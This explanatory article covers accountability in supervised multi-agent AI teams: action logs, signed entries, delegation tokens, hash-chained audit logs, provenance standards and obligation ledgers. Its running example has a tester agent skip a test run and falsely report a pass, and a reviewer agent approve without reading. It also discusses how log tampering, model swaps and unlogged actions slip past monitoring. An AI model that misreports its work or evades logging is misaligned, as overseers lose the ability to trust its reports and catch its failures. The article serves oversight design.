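# Tracking accountability and detecting neglected duties in supervised multi-agent AI systems

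## Supervised agent teams and the meaning of neglect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal in a loop. The model reads its instructions, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code runner, reads the result, and picks the next step. A multi-agent system puts several of these agents on one job. In a supervised system, a supervisor, usually an AI agent itself, hands tasks to worker agents and checks their work. The supervisor and workers all act for a principal, the person or organisation the job is for.

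Splitting work this way makes skipped tasks hard to detect because, unlike wrong actions, they leave no entry in the logs. If an agent that skipped a task also reports it as done, the run may look normal to the supervisor.

### How a supervised team works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working team of this kind, which runs the Research feature of its Claude models. When a user submits a question, the supervisor, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off the agent's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens (word fragments). The lead agent then creates worker agents and gives each one a part of the question. The workers search separately and report back. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to run another round. At the end, it passes everything to one more agent,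 which matches each claim to a source.

At first, the lead agent in Anthropic's system gave workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others ran the same searches on 2025 supply chains. These workers did not neglect a duty, because the lead agent had not told them which part was theirs. Anthropic concluded that each assignment needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

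*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a task assigns responsibility and authority along with the work, and so makes someone accountable for the result. It proposes that a supervisor should delegate a task only if it can check the outcome precisely, and should keep splitting the task until the pieces fit the available checks, such as automated tests. Both sides would also agree on the monitoring before the work starts. This is a design proposal, not a report on a running system, but it is right to put these decisions first, because a supervisor that has not decided what counts as done will struggle to show later that an agent did not do the task.

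*Overlaying Governance* (2026) takes the three roles in a delegated duty from a legal reference work and applies them to agents: the delegator assigns the duty, the delegate must perform it, and the obligee is entitled to its performance. An obligation is a piece of work that a named agent must do, with a condition for completion and, where possible, a deadline.

### An example: the untested patch

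A software company asks a supervisor to fix a bug and publish the fix the same afternoon. At 13:00 the supervisor assigns four tasks. The coder must write a patch. The tester must run the full test suite on the patch by 14:00 and file a report. The reviewer must read the test report before approving the patch. The releaser must publish the patch once the reviewer approves it.

The coder delivers a faulty patch at 13:15. The test suite takes twenty minutes and includes a test that would have caught the fault, but the tester never starts it. At 13:50 the tester files a report claiming a pass, with no test output attached. The reviewer approves the patch without opening the report, the releaser publishes it, and the company's customers install it. The supervisor has received only four messages, each announcing a finished task.

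### Cause, duty, blame and having to answer

The question "Who is responsible for the faulty release?" is unclear because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to introduce four senses of the word, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. *Organizational structure and responsibility* (Grossi et al., 2007), which is about groups of software agents, likewise treats "who did that?", "who gets the blame?" and "who is accountable?" as separate questions. For a supervised team, it helps to distinguish between causing an outcome, having a duty, being to blame, and having to answer to someone.

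Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's act or omission brought about an outcome, whether or not the agent is to blame. All four workers plausibly bear some of it, and formal measures exist for how much. But causation alone does very little to establish who is accountable, especially for omissions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example from the accountability scholar Melvin Dubnick: two people meet and marry because a third did not take the empty seat between them on a bus. The third person is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ever hold him to account for it. Likewise, every other agent the company runs failed to test the patch that afternoon, and the tester's omission stands out only because testing was the tester's job.

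That job is a duty, or what Cranefield and Oren call task-based or forward-looking responsibility. It existed at 13:00, before anything had gone wrong.

On the usual philosophical view, an agent that caused an outcome is to blame only if it had some control over what happened and knew, or was in a position to know, what it was doing. The releaser is a clear example of an agent that caused a problem without being to blame. It published the fault, but it was instructed to publish approved patches and it had an approval.

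Having to answer to someone for work is different from doing the work or having a duty to do it. The supervisor wrote no code and did not have to run the tests, but the company will still ask it for an explanation.

| Agent | Part in the faulty release | Duty | What the agent did about the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Wrote the fault | Write a patch | Did the work, badly |
| Tester | Left the fault undetected | Run the suite by 14:00 and report | Skipped the run and claimed a pass |
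| Reviewer | Approved the faulty patch | Read the report before approving | Approved without reading |
| Releaser | Published the faulty patch | Publish after approval | Did as instructed |

### Accountability, from ministers to software

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to an explanation. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements must be present. The consequences need not be punishments, and the forum need not impose them itself, but if no consequence is possible, the actor is only volunteering information. The political scientist Mark Bovens developed this definition for European Union officials, but it applies to agent teams with little change.

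This narrow definition excludes transparency and some forms of control, both of which people often mistake for accountability. Transparency does not qualify because open information "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum". A complete log of the tester's activity does not make the tester accountable if nobody examines it. Similarly, if the company's software blocked any patch without a completed test run, it would control the releaser, but no one would be explaining their actions to anyone.

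Bovens also observes that most links in a chain of delegation are both forum and actor. A minister, for example, is the forum for civil servants and an actor before parliament. The supervisor is in the same position, since the tester answers to it and it answers to the company. Bovens uses "the problem of many hands" for cases where an outsider cannot tell who in an organisation did what. He sees four strategies for dealing with it: hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or any member for the conduct of all, or each member for their own contribution. He considers the last, individual accountability, much the fairest. It is also the only one that depends on knowing each member's contribution, so a team without good records is pushed towards the cruder strategies.

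Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for a software agent to participate in such a relationship, both giving accounts and demanding them. They rename the actor and the forum, and divide the process into three phases: the agent informs, the two sides debate, and the forum judges. They also discuss the three purposes that Bovens finds in the literature on public accountability: control, preventing concentrations of power, and learning. They consider the second probably less relevant to software, and use the other two to support their claim that accountability improves a system. A rational agent that expects to answer for a goal will give it priority and more resources to avoid sanctions, and can point out mitigating circumstances if it fails. The forum can order remedies and change the rules for everyone.

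Their example is an invented earthquake relief mission. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route, meets an unmapped obstacle and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map. The robot answers that its rules allow a request only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old, so it broke no rule. The operator changes the rule, sends a delivery drone with the supplies, and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. Days later, the postponement causes several of them to stop working, and the operator has to answer to a superior for not consulting a technician.

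The scenario is fictional and the paper states a viewpoint, so neither measures an effect. The argument from learning also seems stronger than the argument from sanctions. Sanctions work only if the agent weighs future penalties, and it is far from obvious that a language model used for one afternoon of testing does so. But a supervisor that finds out why the test suite did not run can rewrite the assignment or use another tester, whatever the first one cares about. Cranefield and Oren themselves warn that remedies pile up into bureaucracy, and their drone example shows how one remedy can cause the next failure.

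### What counts as dereliction

Dereliction is an agent's failure, without a valid excuse, to meet an obligation that its supervisor assigned and that it was able to meet. The term is rare in technical writing, and the idea is most developed in military law. The US Department of Defense's text of the offence requires that the accused had certain duties, knew or reasonably should have known of them, and was derelict in performing them, whether wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. In *United States v. Blanks*, the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces confirmed that negligence can be enough, without intent. The Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals' *United States v. Nelson* quotes the rule that a person is not derelict if the failure comes from ineptitude rather than wilfulness, negligence or culpable inefficiency.

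For worker agents, the definition comes to five conditions:

1. The supervisor assigned the duty to this agent.
2. The agent knew of the duty.
3. The agent was able to meet it.
4. The agent did not meet it in time.
5. No excuse holds.

The tester clearly meets the first condition, because the 13:00 assignment names the tester and the task. A software agent can be said to know of an assignment if the assignment is in the text it is working from. In a long run, the system may cut off the oldest text, and an agent that has lost its assignment this way no longer knows of it in any useful sense. The tester's run was short, and its instructions were still in the text.

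Ability is the hardest condition to establish. The tester had the patch at 13:15, permission to run the suite, and forty-five minutes for a twenty-minute job. But Anthropic notes that agents behave differently from one run to the next even with identical prompts, so a single run cannot prove that an agent is unable to do a task or that it can do it reliably. A record of the same agent repeatedly completing the same kind of task would be better evidence.

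The standard for timing is the one the supervisor set, not the best conceivable performance. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi passenger who accepted an estimate of 20 to 30 minutes and so has no complaint about a ride of 25. A tester that finished at 13:59 would have been slow but blameless, whereas this one had run nothing by 14:00. The supervisor could have excused the tester by ordering it at 13:20 to drop everything for an urgent security problem, but gave no such order, so the tester was derelict.

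The reviewer also neglected its duty. It had to read the report before approving, so its deadline was the approval itself rather than a set time. It could open the file but approved without doing so. The reviewer is not excused by the report being false, because it did not rely on the report.

The tester's false claim is a separate wrong. The tester would have been derelict at 14:00 even if it had stayed silent or admitted that the suite had not run, though admitting it would have given the supervisor time to stop the release.

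Small changes to the story produce failures that are not dereliction:

- **Inability.** The tester tries to run the suite, gets the configuration wrong each time, and reports that it has no result. The supervisor needs a more capable tester.
- **A blocked task.** The test server is down until 15:00, and the tester says so. Here it matters that agents speak up. Among the principles that Cranefield and Oren report from earlier work by Matteo Baldoni and colleagues is that an agent should state what resources it needs when it takes on a goal. If it asks for too little and the organisation accepts, the agent is accountable for having declared an impossible goal possible.
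- **An ambiguous assignment.** The supervisor tells the coder and the tester together to "make sure the patch gets tested", and each leaves it to the other. *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, a paper on duties that fall on a whole group, treats the structure of the organisation and the division of the task as what determines the responsible agent. If the supervisor never divided the task, the failure lies in the assignment.
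- **A wrong action.** The coder wrote a patch, as instructed, and made a mistake in it. This boundary depends on wording. Had the assignment said that the patch must pass the test suite, the coder would have left an obligation unmet too, and the question would move on to whether it was able to meet it.

None of the five conditions depends on what the tester wanted. Its training may have rewarded short runs, it may have lost track of the task, or something closer to deceit may have been involved. Tomašev and colleagues complain that work between AI agents is currently too opaque to tell incompetence from malice, but a finding of dereliction doesn't require telling them apart. It concerns conduct: what the supervisor assigned, what the agent received, what it could do and what it did. It requires no claim that an AI agent has intentions or moral standing, and it leaves legal liability to the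 people and companies involved. The reason for the failure still matters a good deal when deciding how to fix it.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists the work of accountability as establishing facts, applying standards to conduct, and being able to impose sanctions. A supervisor has to do roughly the same to apply the conditions. To establish facts, it needs an action record, which is a time-ordered log of each agent's inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls. To apply standards, it needs an obligation ledger, which lists every obligation with its holder, its status and the evidence of completion. That evidence must be an observable result other than the agent's own word. The supervisor also needs a way to compare the record with the ledger, so that if a test run is due by 14:00 and the log contains none, it can detect the omission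 before the releaser publishes the patch.

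## Recording which agent did what

A supervisor can check whether each agent did its duties only if the action record shows which agent took each action and on whose instructions. The ordinary software that runs an agent's loop usually has this information already, because it handles every message and tool call. That software should write the record, since an agent that writes its own log entries can leave things out.

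### One entry, field by field

At 13:50 the tester files its report. A full entry for that action could look like this:

| Field | The tester's entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | tester-01, with that agent's own signature |
| Model and configuration | Model requested, model that answered, version 14 of the tester's instructions and tools |
| Input | The 13:00 assignment and the coder's patch |
| Output | "All tests passed" |
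| Tool call and result | Call: file report, no attachment. Result: accepted |
| Time | 13:50 |
| Parent task | Test the patch, part of the job "fix the bug" |
| Authority | The supervisor's permission to run the suite and file a report on this patch, valid until 14:00 |

The input field shows whether the tester still had its assignment and so knew of its duty. The parent task lets an investigator gather everything the tester did for that assignment. The authority field shows whether an agent overstepped its permission or its supervisor permitted too much.

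The entry is accurate even though the report inside it is false. On its own, the entry shows only that the tester filed a report with nothing attached. To learn that the tester never ran the suite, the supervisor has to check all of the tester's entries from 13:15 to 14:00 and find no call to the test server.

Some systems also record the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Tomašev and colleagues caution that this text does not always match what happens inside the model, so it is weaker evidence than the tool call.

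### Tying an action to one agent

If any program can write to a log's name field, the name there is weak evidence of which agent acted. A stronger method gives each agent its own pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and signs every message with it. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. For example, if a false report carries a testing agent's signature, no other agent could have signed it as long as the testing agent's private key stayed secret.

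To show that an agent had permission to act, which a signature does not, the supervisor can issue a delegation token, a signed statement of what the holder may do and until when. Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens that restrict access to a resource, for example to read-only use of a single project folder. They argue against giving sub-agents a raw API key (a password for programs) because it gives more access than the task needs. An agent that passes its token on can add restrictions, so authority narrows at each step. In the example, the tester's token would let it run the suite and file a report on this patch until 14:00, but not approve or publish anything.

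Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, set out a formal scheme that separates owning an agent from delegating to it. An ownership record pairs an agent with the human who is responsible for it. A delegation record names the human, the agent, a permission, a start time and an end time. The agent may use the permission only if four conditions hold:

- The human owns the agent.
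- The human has delegated this permission to it.
- The current time falls between the start and the end.
- The human has not revoked the delegation.

A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, holds the records. A program on the blockchain checks the conditions before carrying out an action. In the paper's worked example, Alice lets a trading bot make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Trades above $10,000 must wait for 64 blocks (batches of ledger entries), or about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice suspects tampering and revokes the permission while a $50,000 trade is waiting. If she does so 5 blocks after the bot submits the trade, the revocation is final at block 25 and stops the trade. If she waits until block 50, the revocation may come too late, as Ramil and colleagues acknowledge.

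The paper supports the scheme with proofs and this example, but reports no trials on a running system. It covers only delegation from a human to an agent that the human owns, so its definitions don't cover a supervisor that passes authority to a tester. The four conditions determine only whether an agent *may* act, so they would not detect a tester that had permission to run the suite but didn't run it.

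### Shared credentials, copies and changes of model

Suppose the company gives all four workers the same API key. The log would record the company's key both for filing the report and for later approving the patch, so an investigator would have to guess from the content which agent did which. The tester could also approve its own work. To withdraw the tester's access, the company would have to cut off the releaser too.

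Copies cause a similar problem. A supervisor might start three copies of the tester, all with the same model and instructions. Ramil and colleagues include a hash of the model, a short fingerprint computed from its weights, in an agent's identity. They point out that all agents from one release share this hash. Each copy therefore needs its own key and identifier from the moment it starts. If the software duplicates the private key too, nobody can tell from a signature which copy made it. The paper's proof against impersonation does not help, because it assumes that the impostor lacks the key.

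An agent's model can also change mid-task, such as when a provider redirects requests to another version. The agent's key stays the same, so every signature still verifies. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a list of standard field names from an open-source project for monitoring software, has one field for the model requested and another for the model that answered. Filling in both on every entry reveals a change if the answering model is reported honestly. Such changes matter for judging dereliction, because a tester's history of completed test runs is poor evidence of its ability if a different model produced that history.

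A dishonest change is harder to catch because the operator may keep the weights secret, so outsiders cannot recompute the running model's hash. Ramil and colleagues instead compare an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. Their trading bot normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and they set the alarm at a deviation of 45. A response time of 280 milliseconds would trigger it, but 230 would not. Their theorem guarantees detection only if swapping the model pushes some monitored measure past its threshold, and it does not show how many real swaps would do this. A slow network can also trigger the alarm, so an alarm justifies an investigation but does not prove a swap.

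### When a worker delegates further

Suppose the supervisor (A) assigns the testing to the tester (B), and B hands the test run to another agent (C). Tomašev and colleagues list several reasons why A may be unable to monitor C directly: A has no agreement with C, the agents may use different monitoring protocols, and B may not want to reveal its supplier.

Their answer is "transitive accountability via attestation", where an attestation is a signed statement about a piece of work. It goes as follows:

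1. C does the work and gives B proof of it.
2. B checks the work and signs a short report on C's performance, which might include a quality score and the computing time C used.
3. B sends A its own result, together with the attestations for C's part.
4. A checks B's result, and then uses the attestations to check that B verified C's work correctly.

Responsibility follows the same chain. B answers to A for the whole task and cannot avoid responsibility by blaming C, although B can seek redress from C.

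A trusts that B can check C's work and that B actually did so. B's signature proves that B made the statement, not that the statement is true. The tester in the example would have signed "all tests passed" as readily as it wrote it. B might also approve C's work without reading it, as the reviewer did with the patch, collude with C, or unknowingly pass on a forged test log. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify B's monitoring process. That helps establish whether B can check the work, but a certified tester can still skip a particular check. The risk also grows with the length of the chain. If each of five links checks properly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five do so only about 77% of the time.

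The better remedy is evidence that does not depend on B's word. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepts a task as complete once an agent marks it complete, and according to Tomašev and colleagues it has no standard place to attach a chain of signatures. They propose adding a field that specifies what evidence the delegator will accept. Their sample entry, which suits the tester's job well, requires a signed unit-test log and names a separate test-runner agent to validate it. A would then rely on the test runner instead of the tester, which is an improvement if the tester has no control over the runner.

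One proposal for long delegation chains is to add "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. The first option only makes sense if a person or company accepts liability on the agent's behalf, because a language model cannot pay damages.

### Logs that reveal tampering

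Signatures protect the content of an entry, but someone with access to the log could delete the tester's 13:50 entry altogether. A hash chain makes that visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single letter gives a different fingerprint, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

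h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i)

Three entries from the afternoon give this chain, where h_0 is a fixed starting value:

- **Entry 1:** the coder delivers the patch. h_1 = H(h_0, entry_1)
- **Entry 2:** the tester files its report with nothing attached. h_2 = H(h_1, entry_2)
- **Entry 3:** the reviewer approves the patch. h_3 = H(h_2, entry_3)

To check the log, a verifier starts from h_0, recomputes each value and compares it with the stored one. If someone later edits entry 2 to add a fake test output, the recomputed h_2 no longer matches the stored h_2. If the forger replaces the stored h_2 as well, the mismatch moves to h_3, because h_3 was computed from the old h_2. The forger has to rewrite every later value to hide the edit.

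| Change to the log | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 | Mismatch at h_2 |
| Edit entry 2 and recompute h_2 | Mismatch at h_3 |
| Delete entry 2 | Mismatch at h_3, which now follows h_1 |
| Delete entry 3, the last one | No mismatch, unless an outsider holds h_3 |
| Edit entry 2 and recompute h_2 and h_3 | No mismatch, unless an outsider holds h_3 |
| Never log an event | No mismatch, even if an outsider holds h_3 |

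The technique predates AI agents. *VCT* (2026), which applies it to chatbot conversations, credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with a scheme that combined hash chains with changing keys, so that an attacker who took over the logging machine could not secretly alter earlier entries. The paper also notes that a single linear log does not suit conversations that branch. Parallel workers raise a similar problem, which a team could handle by keeping a separate chain for each worker.

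*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, numbers its log entries and reports the first break it finds, including whether it is a gap in the numbers or a mismatched hash. A privileged user who rewrites the entire log can still produce a consistent chain, so operators can copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when an organisation controls its own log, others must still trust that organisation. A trusted timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain can hold the hash instead. Once the company has deposited h_3 with one of these, it cannot rewrite the three entries without detection. Common formats for such logs are at an early stage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a draft agent audit format at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The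 format includes hash chaining and optional signatures.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged, because it is computed only from the logged entries. A test run that nobody logged leaves the same chain as a test run that never happened. The chain also does not correct false entries, so if the tester falsely logged "all tests passed", the chain would preserve that entry.

To make a missing entry informative, the company has to move the logging to a point the agent cannot avoid. If the test server itself logs every run, and its log shows no run of the suite on this patch between 13:15 and 14:00, the suite did not run on the patch in that period. *aiAuthZ* takes this approach for tool calls in general. It runs outside the agent's host machine and appends a log entry for every decision to allow or refuse a call. A call that bypassed aiAuthZ would still leave no entry in its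 log.

### Standards for provenance and tracing

Provenance is the history of how a piece of data was produced. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard describes it with three classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). Relations such as "used" and "was generated by" link them. In the example, the test report is an entity, filing it is an activity, and the tester is an agent.

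*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV, which has no specific terms for prompts or calls to a language model. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent and links each tool execution to the model calls behind it, and each model call to its prompt, model settings and response. A user can then trace a bad result back through every step that contributed to it. The paper demonstrates the extension on a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent picks the control settings for each layer and one bad choice can affect all later layers. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not yet finished. The first implementation also records only an agent's identifier and name, although the extension has room for version details.

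A graph of this kind would show that the reviewer's approval has no "used" link to the test report. If the system captures every file access, the missing link suggests that the reviewer never opened the file. Checking the tester's claim requires more than this graph. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) maps the relations that agent records need onto PROV and finds that most have a counterpart there, at least in a weaker form. The exceptions are "support" and "contradict", because someone has to compare the content of the evidence with that of the claim. PROV can record that a report came from the tester, but it has no direct way to express that the test output contradicts the report.

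OpenTelemetry's conventions cover the same events for day-to-day monitoring. They standardise field names for an agent's identifier and version, its conversation and its use of tools, which makes it easier to combine records from different vendors' software. The fields for invoking an agent don't include the authority under which it acted, so a company that wants to record this has to add a field.

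OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unstable. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative-AI fields in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. A team that adopts them now may later struggle to read its own logs unless it records which version it used.

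### Storage and privacy

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that, under its conventions, systems record the full text of prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results only if the operator opts in. Without that text, the company could see that the tester was active at 13:50 but could not read its assignment or its claim, which would make the failure harder to trace.

The default is reasonable because full records take up space. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability Trial* warns that costs can grow quickly with nested runs and large payloads. If an agent calls its model fifty times with 100,000 tokens of input each time, a log that stores every input in full will hold 5 million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of text, for one agent on one job. Most of that text is repeated, so a log that stores each message once and refers back to it would be much smaller.

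Rubinlake, a consultancy, also recommends keeping only a sample of the records. Sampling works for measuring average speed, but it is a poor way to detect neglected duties. If the company keeps one test-server record in ten, a missing record no longer shows that the tester skipped the run. It would be safer to keep a short entry for every action and save space by keeping less of the full text.

The text is also sensitive. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, and the tester's input might include customer details from a bug report. Ramil and colleagues note that competitors could use behavioural records to work out a trading agent's strategy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data, but expect them to add delay and require more computation.

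*aiAuthZ* computes the hash chain over a fingerprint of each text instead of the text itself, so the company can delete old text without the deletion looking like tampering. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted text, keeps the entry with its fingerprint, and logs the erasure as a new event. An auditor can still verify the chain and see what the system decided, but can no longer read what the agent wrote. The company should therefore set a retention period long enough to cover any investigation and any legal duty to keep logs.

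## Recording which agent owes what

None of the four workers ran the suite that afternoon, but only the tester had a duty to. The supervisor cannot identify this neglect from the log alone, even if the log is complete, and must also check the obligation ledger.

The ledger also determines when an unfinished task counts as a missed duty. At 13:40 nobody had run the suite, but the tester still had just enough time to do it. At 14:00 the suite still had not been run, so the tester had missed a duty.

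### The ledger for the untested patch

After the release, a correct ledger would look like this:

| Holder | Condition | Deadline | Depends on | Status | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | A patch for the bug is in the code repository | None set | Nothing | Met | The patch, delivered at 13:15 |
| Tester | The full suite has run on this patch and a report is on file | 14:00 | The patch | Violated | None: the test server logged no run |
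| Reviewer | The reviewer has read the test report before approving | The moment of approval | The test report | Violated | None: the log shows no access to the report |
| Releaser | The approved patch is public | End of the afternoon | The approval | Met | The published patch and the approval |

If the supervisor had filled in the status column from the four messages it received, every row would read "met". The supervisor should therefore decide at 13:00 what evidence it will accept for each row, and no worker should be able to change the status of its own row.

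The dependency column needs the same care. If the review depends only on a report being on file, the tester's false report lets the review start at 13:50. If it instead depends on the tester's row being marked "met", the review can't start until the test server logs a run, so the faulty patch goes no further.

The coder's row has no deadline, so it can never become "violated". That did no harm this time, but if the coder did nothing, the row would stay open indefinitely and the other three agents would wait.

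### The life cycle of an obligation

Researchers worked out what can happen to such an entry long before language models existed. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as a relation between a debtor x, a creditor y, a group G and a condition p:

C(x, y, G, p)

The debtor is responsible to the creditor for ensuring that the condition becomes true. The group supplies the rules and settles disagreements between them. In the example, the tester is the debtor, the supervisor is the creditor, and the condition is that the suite has run and the report is on file.

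Singh lists six operations on a commitment. An agent can create it, discharge it by making its condition true, or cancel it. The creditor or the group can release the debtor from it. Delegation changes the debtor, and assignment changes the creditor. Agents typically perform most of these operations just by announcing them. Discharge is the exception, because a debtor "cannot always discharge a commitment by just saying so", as the tester tried to do at 13:50.

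*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) adds a trigger to each commitment and describes the states the commitment passes through. Until the trigger occurs, the commitment is conditional and the debtor does not have to act. The tester's trigger was the arrival of the patch at 13:15. If the coder had never delivered the patch, the tester's commitment would have expired through no fault of the tester.

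A supervised team can combine these ideas into one life cycle:

| Status | What puts an obligation there | The tester's job |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The supervisor assigns the work | The 13:00 assignment |
| Accepted | The holder agrees, or its role already commits it | The tester confirms the assignment |
| Active | The trigger occurs | The patch arrives at 13:15 |
| Met | Evidence shows that the condition is true | The test server logs a full run and the report is on file |
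| Violated | The deadline passes without evidence, or the holder drops an active duty | 14:00 comes with no run |
| Cancelled | The supervisor withdraws the work | The supervisor orders the tester at 13:20 to stop |
| Delegated | Another agent takes on the work | The tester hands the run to another agent |

Under the rules of Meneguzzi and colleagues, a debtor violates a commitment by cancelling it after it has been triggered, but there is no violation if the creditor releases the debtor. The ledger should record who ended the commitment and when, so that nobody can invent an excuse afterwards.

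The same rules can miss neglect because a commitment becomes violated only when the debtor cancels it. The tester never cancelled anything, so its commitment would have stayed active for ever. In the table, a commitment therefore also becomes violated when its deadline passes, a change that a simple timer can trigger.

Requiring acceptance prevents one agent from creating duties for another. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which examines promises that AI agents cannot keep, gives the example of an agent telling a user that a colleague will call back. The colleague has not agreed to this, and an agent cannot directly commit another agent. Similarly, if the tester writes that the reviewer will rerun the suite, the reviewer is not obliged to do so. The supervisor can assign work because of the workers' roles, since, as Singh notes, agents typically acquire commitments by adopting a role. Explicit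 acceptance is still useful because it is evidence that the tester received the assignment and gives it a chance to report an obstacle.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies this life cycle to language-model agents. The teams have no central supervisor, so each agent supervises the work it delegates. An agent that receives a request owes nothing until it agrees. Once that agent submits a result, the delegating agent must check the evidence against the agreed criterion before discharging the commitment.

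The researchers tested the system on Claw-Eval, a benchmark with planted failures, and split the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish alone. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, removing the life cycle from the full system lowered its task score from 72.8 to 56.6 and a separate responsibility score from 82.8 to 47.8. The responsibility score averages how often agents report a failure, change course after it and overcome it, together with how much of the task they complete. It counts only explicit error responses as failures, such as those from a broken tool call. The result is therefore good evidence that a life cycle helps agents deal with visible failures, but it does not show that one would catch a tester that silently skips a run.

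In the 1999 scheme, delegation moves the debt to another agent. In his later lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2019) instead has the original debtor remain "ultimately responsible", and Nguyen and colleagues also keep the delegating agent responsible. Removing that explicit responsibility from their system lowered the task score to 60.4. The newer rule is safer for a supervised team, because under the older one the tester could get rid of its duty by passing it to any agent that agreed to take it. In the ledger, delegation should add a row for the new holder and leave the old row open.

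Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018) argue that an organisation should distribute responsibility together with the control an agent needs to reach its goal. For the tester, that means access to the test server. In *Engineering Multiagent Organizations by Accountability and Responsibility* (2019), they want the design to specify which agent must give feedback about its duties to which other agent. In *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (2021), they connect this to robustness, since one agent's failure usually makes the whole system fail unless feedback reaches someone who can act on it. A ledger could have one column for the resources each holder needs and another for the agent it reports to.

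Cranefield and Oren describe how this group's rules link the state of an accountability agreement to an agent's goals, with an implementation in JaCaMo, a platform for programming agent teams. This works well when an agent stores its goals as explicit data. A language-model agent mostly has instructions in text, so a ledger change would have to reach it as a new message, which it might still ignore.

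### Ledgers in working systems

An early practical ledger for language-model agents appears in Microsoft's Magentic-One, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe. Its supervisor, the Orchestrator, directs four workers that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator keeps two ledgers. The task ledger holds known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses, and a plan that assigns steps to agents. The progress ledger holds the Orchestrator's answers to five questions at each step:

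- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team repeats itself or makes no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter exceeds a limit (two in the experiments), the Orchestrator considers what went wrong and writes a new plan. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a later system that works alongside a user, keeps the progress ledger and asks the user to approve the new plan.

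These ledgers work well for detecting that a team is stuck, but they don't record obligations. Fourney and colleagues call the plan a "hint" that neither the Orchestrator nor the workers have to follow exactly, so departing from it breaks no duty. The Orchestrator also judges progress from its task ledger and the conversation, so it would probably treat "all tests passed" as progress and call the reviewer. After each new plan, every agent clears its working text, so a duty that the new plan leaves out can disappear without anyone cancelling it.

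*MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a team for mathematical research, comes closer to an obligation ledger. Each entry has an identifier, a task, an owner and a status, and software checks that every pending entry has an owner. The paper presents this as a way to stop agents from using vague language to fabricate progress. A fixed status field makes false claims easier to spot, but no field holds evidence or a deadline, and an entry falsely marked "done" still fits the format.

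### Linking the ledger to the log

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a system called iCORE that joins the two records. It represents the state of a team as X = (G, Q, Π):

- **The cooperation graph, G,** is an action record drawn as a network. It contains actions and their products, such as messages, patches and tool results, with arrows showing which action produced or used which product.
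- **The obligation graph, Q,** is a ledger drawn as a network. It contains each obligation with its holder and status, and arrows for relations such as dependency.
- **The audit map, Π,** connects them. For each action it gives the obligations affected, the operation performed on each, such as assigning or verifying it, and the certificates that support the change. A certificate states a claim, the evidence for it and who issued it.

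Q has eight statuses. An obligation is *open* when it is known but cannot start, *ready* when it can start, and *blocked* when it is waiting on a recorded condition. It is *closed* when the work is finished, *submitted* when it is waiting to be checked or combined with other work, and *accepted* once it passes validation. A *rejected* obligation has failed validation, and an *invalid* one is unusable under the validation rules.

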